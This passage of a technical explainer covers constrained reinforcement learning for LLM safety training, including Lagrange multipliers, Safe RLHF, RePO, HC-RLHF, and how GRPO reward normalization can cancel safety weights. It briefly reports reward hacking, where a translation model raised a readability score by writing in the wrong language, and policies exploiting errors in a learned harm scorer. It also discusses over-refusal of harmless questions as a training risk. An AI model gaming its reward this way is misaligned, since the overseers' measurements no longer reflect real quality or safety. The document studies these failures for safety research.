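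A policy that responds very sharply to $\lambda$ can also cause oscillation. Suppose the reference model writes the email half the time and the policy fully adapts to each new $\lambda$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Near the budget $\varepsilon$, each update scales the error in $\lambda$ by $1 - \alpha\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/\beta$, so the error shrinks only if $\alpha\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/\beta$ is below 2. With a 5% budget, $\alpha$ has to stay below about 1.7 for *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, and below about 0.04 for R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001.

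### What the multiplier adds to a weighted sum

While $\lambda$ is fixed, the policy update is the same as for a weighted sum, because the term $\lambda\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the policy. With a KL penalty the best policy at that $\lambda$ has a closed form, which Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, use to derive their training method:

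$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T - \lambda C}{\beta}\right)$$

If a constrained run converges, it therefore reaches a policy that some fixed weight would also have produced. Adjusting the multiplier during training helps by finding that weight in one run, and it may also make that policy easier to reach.

The weighted sum and the constraint give the same policy at some weight $\lambda^*$ if any mixture of policies is also an available policy, some policy stays strictly under the harm budget, and a KL penalty makes the best policy at each weight unique. This property is called strong duality. A policy that always refuses is usually strictly under budget. If the budget has no effect on the solution, $\lambda^*$ is 0. Otherwise the selected policy uses the whole budget.

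Without the KL penalty, several policies can tie at $\lambda^*$. In the earlier example, with a 10% budget, the multiplier would hover around 0.625 while training moved back and forth between policies A and C. Policy B would satisfy the budget, but training would never settle on it. Strong duality can also fail for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't produce a blend of their policies.

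When the multiplier does settle, its value shows how much average task reward would rise if the harm limit were loosened slightly. If $\lambda$ ends at 0.4, raising the limit from 5% to 6% should increase average task reward by about 0.4 points.

A developer can also estimate $\lambda^*$ before training the policy. Substituting the closed form into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone,

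$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{ref}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{T-\lambda C}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda\varepsilon$$

whose minimum is at $\lambda^*$. For the phishing prompt with a reference model that complies half the time, $\beta = 0.04$ and a 5% budget, the minimum is at 1.118. Du and colleagues describe an earlier method that learns the multiplier from an explicit formula of this kind and then trains the policy once. The approach suits strong KL penalties. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, the exponential makes a correct answer count $e^{1000}$ times as much as a wrong one, so a few lucky samples would decide the estimate.

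### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training on human feedback. They started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model that often complied with harmful requests. For each pair of responses, annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and marked each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the questions raised agreement between annotators from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety.

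The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model, with the following loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful response and $C_l$ is the cost of the other, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labeled harmful and $-1$ for one labeled harmless. The ranking term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The label terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it, which makes zero a meaningful limit on average cost.

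Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings can push a harmless response's cost above zero, because $K$ responses give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. However, the loss above includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the label terms grow as fast as the ranking terms. In their example, a harmless response ranks as more harmful than another whose cost is fixed at −0.9. Under this loss, the first response's cost would settle at −0.45, which is still on the safe side.

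Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of the cost model's output and update the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The policy update is also divided by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier changes the balance between reward and cost without making the whole update much larger. Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it makes a small multiplier slow to react. For the same small excess over the limit, $\lambda$ rises about a hundredth as much from 0.1 as from 1.

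The researchers trained the model in three rounds. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, retrained the reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses. The share of responses on the evaluation set that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains come from the whole procedure, including three rounds of new data, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

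In an ablation, Dai and colleagues replaced the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 and used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with Alpaca's. Penalties of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, while penalties of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness. Penalties of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but did worse than the multiplier.

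This result is a little surprising because, by duality, some fixed penalty should match a constrained run that has converged. The right value may have been between the ones tested, or a changing penalty may have helped the policy learn. A large fixed penalty also makes the KL penalty relatively weaker unless the developer rescales the total reward. The experiment is good evidence that a multiplier can remove the need to sweep over fixed weights, but weaker evidence that it reaches trade-offs no fixed weight can. The task reward was a learned helpfulness score, so the experiment doesn't show how a multiplier affects mathematics accuracy.

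### Very safe answers that offset harmful ones

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still produce harmful responses, because safe responses offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example with two prompts, one response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

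Their remedy, RePO, replaces $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so extremely safe responses can't offset harmful ones in the average. In one test, they started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit didn't make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The cost model that supplied the training signal also produced the average cost and the first safety column. GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts.

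| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model (%) | Safe, GPT-4 (%) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 | +0.16 |

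The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows the loophole. Its average cost of −6.92 is well within the limit, yet the cost model rated 23% of its responses unsafe. GPT-4 also rated RePO safer on both models, so the improvement isn't limited to the scorer used in training. The Llama comparison is fairer, because Peng and colleagues used an already released Safe RLHF model for Alpaca instead of training their own.

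RePO, however, drops the budget. Its penalty weight grows by the average of $\max(C,0)$ at each step, so it rises as long as any response is harmful and never falls. The developer has to cap it, and the final balance then depends on the cap and the length of the run. Peng and colleagues accept this because they want every response to be safe, and strong duality will probably fail under that requirement. Their implementation also updates safe responses on helpfulness alone, much like a response gate. Training can therefore make a curt refusal less likely because it is unhelpful, while also making the harmful phishing email less likely.

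A developer who wants to keep a limit on average cost can prevent harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones by giving each harmless response a cost of 0 and each harmful one a cost of 1. No cost is then negative, and the average is the harm rate. The two responses in the example would average 0.5, which exceeds any sensible limit. The multiplier can still fall once the policy meets the limit.

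Even then, a budget doesn't control which kinds of harm occur. If phishing requests are 5% of the harmful prompts, a model that always writes phishing emails and refuses every other harmful request meets a 5% budget. Separate budgets and multipliers for different kinds of harm would prevent this, provided each batch contains enough prompts of each kind to measure its harm rate.

When harm varies in severity, a low average can also hide rare but extreme cases. *Saute RL* reports results on a simulated driving task for a method that aims to limit the worst outcomes. The method's average cost was 1.02 and the 90th percentile was 0, but the 99th percentile was 39.

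### Testing the limit on new prompts

A measured harm rate is only an estimate, and the true rate may be over budget. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. During training it uses a multiplier, but with a stricter limit that adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. It then runs the trained model on the reserved prompts and computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

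$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost on $m$ reserved prompts, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's $t$ distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. The chance of approving a model that exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$.

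Suppose the budget is 5%, $\delta$ is 10% and the measured harm rate is 4.5%. The upper bound is 4.9% with 4,000 reserved prompts, so the model passes, but 5.3% with 1,000, so it fails. The guarantee also weakens if a developer keeps retraining and testing on the same prompts. If five unsafe candidates are tested this way, the chance that at least one is approved could be as high as 50%.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a $\delta$ of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials don't show whether the test rejects unsafe models. In a single trial per setting with Llama3.2-3B, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met average-cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. GPT-4 also judged the HC-RLHF model more harmless than the Safe RLHF model on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29. Part of this advantage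 probably comes from training under a stricter limit, and a developer could do the same with Safe RLHF by choosing a lower threshold.

The guarantee covers average cost on prompts like those in the test, so very safe responses can still offset harmful ones, and it doesn't protect against new kinds of attack. A bigger problem is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without Safe RLHF's label terms, so nothing in the loss ties a cost of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful. The test can therefore certify a limit whose meaning is unclear. It would be more useful if each response had a cost of 0 or 1.

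### A fixed penalty above the limit

A developer can also keep the budget and drop the multiplier updates. Pandit and colleagues train on

$$\mathbb{E}[T] - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C] - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

with $\lambda$ fixed. Unlike RePO, this method applies the maximum to the average, so it allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones if costs can be negative. It differs from a weighted sum because the penalty disappears once the policy is under budget.

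They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $v$ if $\lambda \ge R_{max}/v$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. With task rewards of 0 or 1, guaranteeing an overshoot of at most one percentage point would require a $\lambda$ of at least 100. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, which is true of an answer check. If rewards can range from $-R_{max}$ to $R_{max}$, the bound doubles.

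Under strong duality, a much smaller penalty is enough, because any $\lambda$ above $\lambda^*$ makes the best policy meet the limit exactly. In the phishing example, any penalty above 1.118 works. The main attraction of the method is that a developer only has to choose a large enough penalty.

The size of the penalty seems to matter more in practice. With $\lambda$ fixed at 30, Pandit and colleagues found that every tested response met their safety threshold, but many became much less helpful. When $\lambda$ varied between 3 and 10, responses stayed more helpful, but many responses to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe. Noise in the measured harm rate may explain part of this. With 100 harmful prompts in a batch and a true harm rate of 5%, the measured rate varies by about two percentage points either way, so the penalty applies in some batches and not in others. A large penalty has such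 a strong effect in the batches where it applies that it can keep harm well below the budget.

They also tested the penalty and their cost model separately. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (%) | Safe and helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
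| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6 | 90.3 |

Changing only the cost model improved safety by 11.3 points, and changing only the objective, to a fixed penalty, improved it by 6.3. With the new cost model already in place, the fixed penalty added 18.3 points. The test prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training data, which favors that model.

The size of the scorer's effect is also uncertain. On 1,000 labeled examples, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and was 57.8% accurate overall. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for their own cost models. The two groups may have used different versions or cutoffs. If a cost model's zero point is in the wrong place, the multiplier enforces the wrong limit.

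### Limiting harm or protecting accuracy

In a reasoning run, the developer can choose which measure to limit. Instead of maximizing accuracy within a harm budget, the run can minimize harm while keeping accuracy above a floor $a$:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[T] \ge a$$

A multiplier $\mu$ now applies to the task reward, and the policy step maximizes $\mu T - C$. Under the same conditions as before, the two problems have the same set of best trade-offs. If a harm budget of 5% leads to 80% accuracy, an accuracy floor of 80% leads back to 5% harm, with $\mu = 1/\lambda$. The choice still matters because the developer doesn't know in advance how much accuracy a harm budget will sacrifice or how much harm an accuracy floor will leave.

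A harm budget is also usually easier to meet than an accuracy floor. A model can nearly always meet the budget by refusing, and refusing harmful requests doesn't reduce mathematics accuracy if the model can tell them from mathematics problems. An accuracy floor may be higher than the model can reach. If so, $\mu$ keeps growing until the safety reward hardly matters, and the model may end up harmful and still below the floor.

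A floor can also limit how much a run improves reasoning. If a model starts at 60% accuracy and the developer sets the floor there, $\mu$ falls to 0 once accuracy is above 60%, and the mathematics problems no longer contribute to training, even if the model could have reached 80%. Raising the floor during training would help, but the developer would need to know how fast accuracy can rise. A harm budget keeps the task reward active throughout, so it works better when one run has to teach both reasoning and safety.

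A floor on accuracy makes more sense for a safety stage after reasoning training, when the aim is to preserve accuracy the model already has. The developer might allow accuracy to fall by one point and reduce harm as much as possible within that limit. The gradient correction in *SAVeR²* applies a similar idea at each step but doesn't set a floor on total accuracy.

Minimizing harm also means training against the learned harm scorer for the whole run, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the scorer's mistakes. With a harm budget, the incentive to lower the score further weakens once the measured harm rate is low enough. An answer check is usually harder to exploit, so it is better suited to being optimized throughout training.

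Neither version prevents over-refusal by itself. A model can keep its mathematics accuracy while refusing harmless questions about killing a computer process, because those questions don't count towards the floor. The problem is worse when the run minimizes harm, since refusing anything that looks dangerous may lower the measured harm a little further. A second multiplier for needless refusals, like the one in Han's run, would work with either version.

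## Normalizing rewards so that weights and multipliers take effect

In GRPO, a multiplier can increase throughout training without changing what the policy learns. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, and on some prompts this cancels a multiplier or a fixed safety weight completely. Developers can omit the division or normalize each reward before weighting it, but both options change how a weight should be interpreted.

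### How the multiplier cancels

In Han's run, the base reward on a harmful prompt with no answer to check is $1 - h$, where $h$ is the harm score. The penalty subtracts a further $\lambda h$, so the total is $1 - (1+\lambda)h$. Suppose four responses have harm scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

| Harm score | Reward, $\lambda=0$ | Reward, $\lambda=2$ | Normalized advantage, any $\lambda$ | Undivided advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Undivided advantage, $\lambda=2$ |
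|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1.26 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.63 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.63 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.26 | +0.4 | +1.2 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 triples both the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, every advantage triples, as the Lagrangian requires. When Han trained with the usual division by the standard deviation, the multiplier rose but harm did not fall.

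The division also hides how serious the harm is. Four responses with harm scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0 get the same normalized advantages as the four in the table. Small errors by the scorer on harmless responses can therefore move the policy as much as real differences in harm.

Rewards can also be divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose the batch also contains a mathematics problem with two right and two wrong answers. When $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 2, the harmless response's advantage rises from 0.96 to 1.58, while a right answer's falls from 1.20 to 0.66. The ratio of the first to the second triples, but partly because the mathematics update became weaker. Han objects to batch scaling for this reason.

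Leaving out the division is also risky. Liu and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model whose correctness reward had six times the range of its format reward, as in He and colleagues' runs. Averaged over five runs, the model produced correctly formatted output 76.33% of the time with standard GRPO and 0% of the time without the division. Accuracy hardly changed, at 30.18% with standard GRPO and 29.26% without the division.

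The larger correctness scale can't fully explain this, because both versions add the same two rewards. The difference probably comes from groups in which every response is equally wrong but some have the right format. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives these groups full-sized advantages. Without the division, their advantages are much smaller than in groups whose responses differ in correctness. So the division that cancels a multiplier can also preserve the effect of a small reward, and a developer who removes it needs to put the rewards on sensible scales first.

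### When both rewards vary

On some prompts, responses differ in both task success and safety. If $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group, and $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the rewards normalized separately, then normalizing the sum $R = w_T T + w_S S$ gives

$$A_i = \frac{w_T\sigma_T}{\sigma_R}\,z_{T,i} + \frac{w_S\sigma_S}{\sigma_R}\,z_{S,i}$$

where

$$\sigma_R^2 = w_T^2\sigma_T^2 + w_S^2\sigma_S^2 + 2w_Tw_S\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)$$

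The factors in front of $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the effective weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) derives them for any number of rewards and costs.

Suppose a user asks for a network scanner and the model writes four programs, two of which pass the tests. One passing program and one failing program each come with mildly harmful advice that scores 0.2 for harm. With both weights at 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the task reward ($\sigma_T$), 0.1 for the safety reward ($\sigma_S$) and 0.51 for the combined reward ($\sigma_R$). The effective weights are therefore 0.98 for the task and 0.20 for safety.

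This may be appropriate, because the developer's rewards give 1 for a working program and subtract 0.2 for this advice, and the advantages keep that ratio. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that, in general, the shared denominator changes the size of a group's update but preserves the relative weights in the numerator. Girgis and colleagues warn that changing one multiplier alters the relative contribution of the other terms. That is true across a batch, because each group has its own denominator, but within a group every term has the same denominator.

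The denominator causes more trouble when the rewards conflict. Suppose the task weight is 1, two responses to the phishing request are phishing emails with $T=1$ and $S=-1$, and two are refusals that score 0 on both rewards.

| Safety weight | Email's advantage, sum normalized | Email's advantage, sum undivided | Email's advantage, each reward normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
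| 0.9 | +1 | +0.05 | +0.1 |
| 1.1 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Normalizing the sum makes the safety weight control only the direction of the update, not its size. Below 1, the update favors the email at full strength, and above 1 it opposes the email just as strongly. A multiplier that drifts between 0.9 and 1.1 would therefore keep reversing the update. Near 1, the two rewards almost cancel, so tiny scoring errors produce large advantages. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how negative covariance between rewards shrinks the denominator and amplifies noise. *DVAO* avoids this problem by dividing by the sum of the weighted standard deviations, which doesn't shrink when the rewards conflict.

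### Normalizing each reward first

The other remedy is to reverse the order, so that each reward is divided by its own standard deviation before the weights apply:

$$A_i = w_T\,z_{T,i} + w_S\,z_{S,i}$$

On the harmful prompt from the first table, the most harmful response now gets $-1.26(1+\lambda)$, or about −3.79 at $\lambda = 2$, so the multiplier has an effect again. Rescaling a reward from 0–1 to 0–100 makes no difference.

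*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with equal weights. It proves that when the rewards are uncorrelated and their sum is normalized, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the sum's. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward first makes both correlations 0.71. Dropping the division by the sum's standard deviation doesn't help, because each reward's share of the sum stays the same.

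The translation experiments in *MO-GRPO* show that a model can sacrifice accuracy when another reward dominates. The experiments trained three-billion-parameter models with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by writing in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the original model's in 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the output wasn't Chinese with GRPO, compared with 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

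But the readability scorer also contributed to the problem, because it gave high scores to text in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for such text, the two shares fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and *MO-GRPO* led in preference by only 74.0% to 71.5%. They also tried fixed means and standard deviations estimated from earlier translation data, and again saw no reward hacking. Giving each reward a reasonable scale seems to matter more than recalculating the scale for every group.

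That is useful for safety training, because normalizing harm within each group discards its severity. In the network scanner example with equal weights, a working program with the mildly harmful advice gets $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as a harmless program that fails. If the advice scored 1.0 for harm instead of 0.2, the advantages would be the same. A fixed divisor would preserve the difference in severity, but the spread of scores can change between datasets or over a run, and Ichihara and colleagues report that such differences made training unstable.

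Separate normalization also changes the objective. Suppose the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and the policy responds harmfully to a prompt with probability $p_h$. Normalization divides the cost by its standard deviation, which is close to $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ in large groups, so training effectively reduces $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_h}$ instead of $p_h$. Cutting the harm rate from 6% to 5% on one prompt then counts about 2.2 times as much as cutting it from 51% to 50% on another. The multiplier can still enforce a limit on the average harm rate, but the developer can no longer use its final value to determine how much task reward a looser limit would gain. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

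*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that correlated rewards also gain extra influence. Suppose a developer adds a backup safety scorer whose scores correlate at 0.9 with the first's. With equal weights and a task reward uncorrelated with either, each safety score's covariance with the total advantage is 1.9, compared with 1 for the task, so the backup nearly doubles the effective weight on safety.

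GDPO also applies the weights after normalizing each reward separately, then normalizes the advantages over the batch to keep their size steady. Liu and colleagues argue for it mainly using groups of two responses. If one response earns neither of two rewards, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the other earns one reward or both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains that, with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference in reward. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when the other response earns both rewards as when it earns one.

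They also say that GDPO recovers a signal when three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, but it doesn't when the two rewards have equal weights. The second reward is one minus the first, so the normalized scores cancel exactly, as the task and safety rewards do for the phishing email at a weight of 1.

GDPO gave modest gains on most tests. Average tool-calling accuracy rose from 30.18% with GRPO to 32.81% at 1.5 billion parameters, and from 39.20% to 40.87% at 3 billion. The largest gain was on AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and trained for accuracy and brevity scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly prevented the drop in accuracy seen with GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains models without answer checks, also found lower accuracy when it combined rewards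 before normalizing them, because one reward's gradient was about ten times as large as the other's.

Normalization doesn't guarantee that the model responds to a change in weight, as Liu and colleagues found with their easily earned length reward. When the rewards conflict, equal weights can stop progress on both. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a preference score that favored long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length. With *MO-GRPO*, the preference score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44.

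Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter equally. They add that equal weights may be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that separate normalization still weights the rewards implicitly and allows their gradients to interfere with each other. A developer still has to choose the weights or use multipliers to set them.

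### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues combine separate normalization with multipliers in a method they call Constrained GRPO. Each cost is 0 or 1, so each limit is a rate. They rescale the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they add up to 1. They tested the method on a simple grid game, simulated driving and grade-school mathematics, each time against a version that normalizes the summed reward.

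In the game, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and a battery drains as the agent moves. The agent was allowed to step on lava or run low on battery at most 1% of the time. Over five runs with each method, agents trained with separate normalization used the permitted 1%, reached the goal more often and varied less between runs. With the summed reward, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small.

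The cancellation probably explains this. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so in many groups the goal reward doesn't vary and attempts differ in reward only through the lava penalty. GRPO then applies that penalty at full strength whatever its weight. Tests with fixed weights fit this explanation. With the summed reward, a lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated lava steps, while with separate normalization the lava rate fell gradually as the weight rose.

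For the driving test, Girgis and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans four seconds of driving. It had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and follow the correct direction, each at least 99% of the time. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar goals. They also trained models with fixed weights, either all equal or tuned to put 0.8 on staying on the drivable area. They trained others on the benchmark's own score, which multiplies the rule scores by the driving quality score, so breaking any rule gives zero. PPO-Lagrangian is Proximal Policy Optimization with multipliers.

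All figures below are out of 100. The synthetic scenes start the car in a slightly wrong position, which it has to correct.

| Training | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes | In drivable area, real | Progress, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 65.1 | 44.4 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| GRPO, multiplied score | 61.2 | 38.1 | 80.0 | 94.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights, summed | 44.5 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 96.8 |
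| GRPO, equal weights, separate | 49.0 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 95.4 |
| GRPO, tuned weights, summed | 46.3 | 35.0 | 64.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, tuned weights, separate | 62.3 | 38.5 | 76.5 | 89.0 |
| PPO, multiplied score | 58.9 | 41.5 | 73.1 | 86.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 73.7 | 53.6 | 89.1 | 72.1 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed | 74.3 | 43.6 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 77.4 | 51.6 | 92.8 | 79.6 |

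Every model trained with fixed weights or the multiplied score did worse overall than the model it started from. When all of the policy's plans break some rule, multiplication scores them all zero, which leaves the policy little to learn from. With the summed reward, raising the weight on the drivable area from 0.25 to 0.8 improved compliance by only 1.8 points, probably because of cancellation again. If every plan in a group stays on the road, or every plan leaves it, any difference in progress still gets a full-sized advantage despite its small weight.

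The training curves of the constrained runs show the same pattern. With the summed reward, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero, but the policy kept increasing its progress for much of the run. With separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions later became more common, the collision multiplier rose and the policy's priorities shifted.

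Multipliers improved the overall score more than separate normalization did. With separate normalization, replacing the tuned weights with multipliers raised the score by 15.1 points on real scenes. Adding separate normalization to runs with multipliers raised it by 3.1 points on real scenes and 8.0 on synthetic ones. The constrained runs still missed the 99% limit for the drivable area on the test scenes. PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better than Constrained GRPO on the synthetic scenes.

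The mathematics experiment used GSM8K and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The main reward favored short answers. The constraints required correct answers at least 75%, 90% or 95% of the time, depending on model size. They also required the right format and an integer answer 99% of the time. None of the constraints concerned harm.

| Training | 1.5B correct (%) | 3B correct (%) | 7B correct (%) | 7B average tokens |
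|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 | 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 257 |

At 7 billion parameters, accuracy was 15.6 points higher with separate normalization than with the summed reward, and answers were about twice as long. GDPO also normalizes each reward separately but has no multipliers, and its accuracy was 11.9 points lower than Constrained GRPO's. In this experiment, a model trained using GRPO with a reward for brevity needed both separate normalization and multipliers to stay accurate. PPO-Lagrangian matched Constrained GRPO's accuracy at 7 billion parameters but was far less accurate at 3 billion, and it requires training a second network to predict rewards.

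We can't tell from the results whether any run improved reasoning, because the comparison leaves out the models' accuracy before training. Girgis and colleagues say that every run met its limits on the training problems and that performance shifted slightly on the test. But the shift was large for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the summed reward, which scored 73.1%, 22 points below the 95% it was required to reach. This gap is another reason to test limits on new prompts.

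The closest equivalent of this experiment in safety training is minimizing harm while keeping accuracy above a floor, with length standing in for harm. Every GSM8K answer can be scored for both length and correctness, but in a safety run the mathematics problems and the harmful requests are usually different prompts. Normalization then mainly affects how much one kind of prompt counts relative to the other.

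### Groups with nothing to compare

None of these methods creates a safety signal in a group whose responses are all equally safe or equally harmful. If each response is safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains both kinds is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

as Chen and colleagues show. With eight responses and $p = 0.05$, this is about 34%. The formula is symmetric, so the chance is also 34% when the policy responds safely 95% of the time.

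| Chance of the rarer outcome | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |

If every response in a group gets the same safe-or-harmful score, each response's safety advantage is zero, so weighting it has no effect. When Chen and colleagues ran GRPO on harmful prompts, half of the eight-response groups contained only unsafe responses.

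Such groups are common because models behave consistently on a given prompt. If a model had a 58% chance of responding harmfully to every prompt, only about 1% of groups of eight would be entirely harmful. A model with the same average that nearly always complies with some requests and nearly always refuses others produces far more of these groups. The requests it nearly always complies with rarely provide a safety signal, even though they need one most.

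The update on these prompts may still change the policy. Some versions of GRPO add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses. Chen and colleagues prove that when all reachable responses are unsafe and earn the same reward, the bonus and the KL penalty together spread probability more evenly over those responses. In their runs on difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while they became more varied in meaning.

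A task reward can make the policy more harmful. If all eight responses to the phishing request are phishing emails, the penalty lowers their rewards equally, and only the task reward differs between them. Standard GRPO then trains the policy to write the more convincing ones, whether the multiplier is 1 or 100. In Constrained GRPO, a higher multiplier reduces the task reward's weight, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

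Larger groups make a mixed result more likely for each prompt, but they require more responses. With 800 responses at $p=0.05$, a developer can sample 100 groups of eight and expect about 34 mixed ones, or 50 groups of 16 and expect about 28. A graded harm score provides a signal even when all the responses are harmful, since the least harmful one still gets the highest reward. If those responses differ only slightly, though, normalization magnifies the scorer's errors along with any real difference. Beacon's prewritten safe responses avoid the problem.

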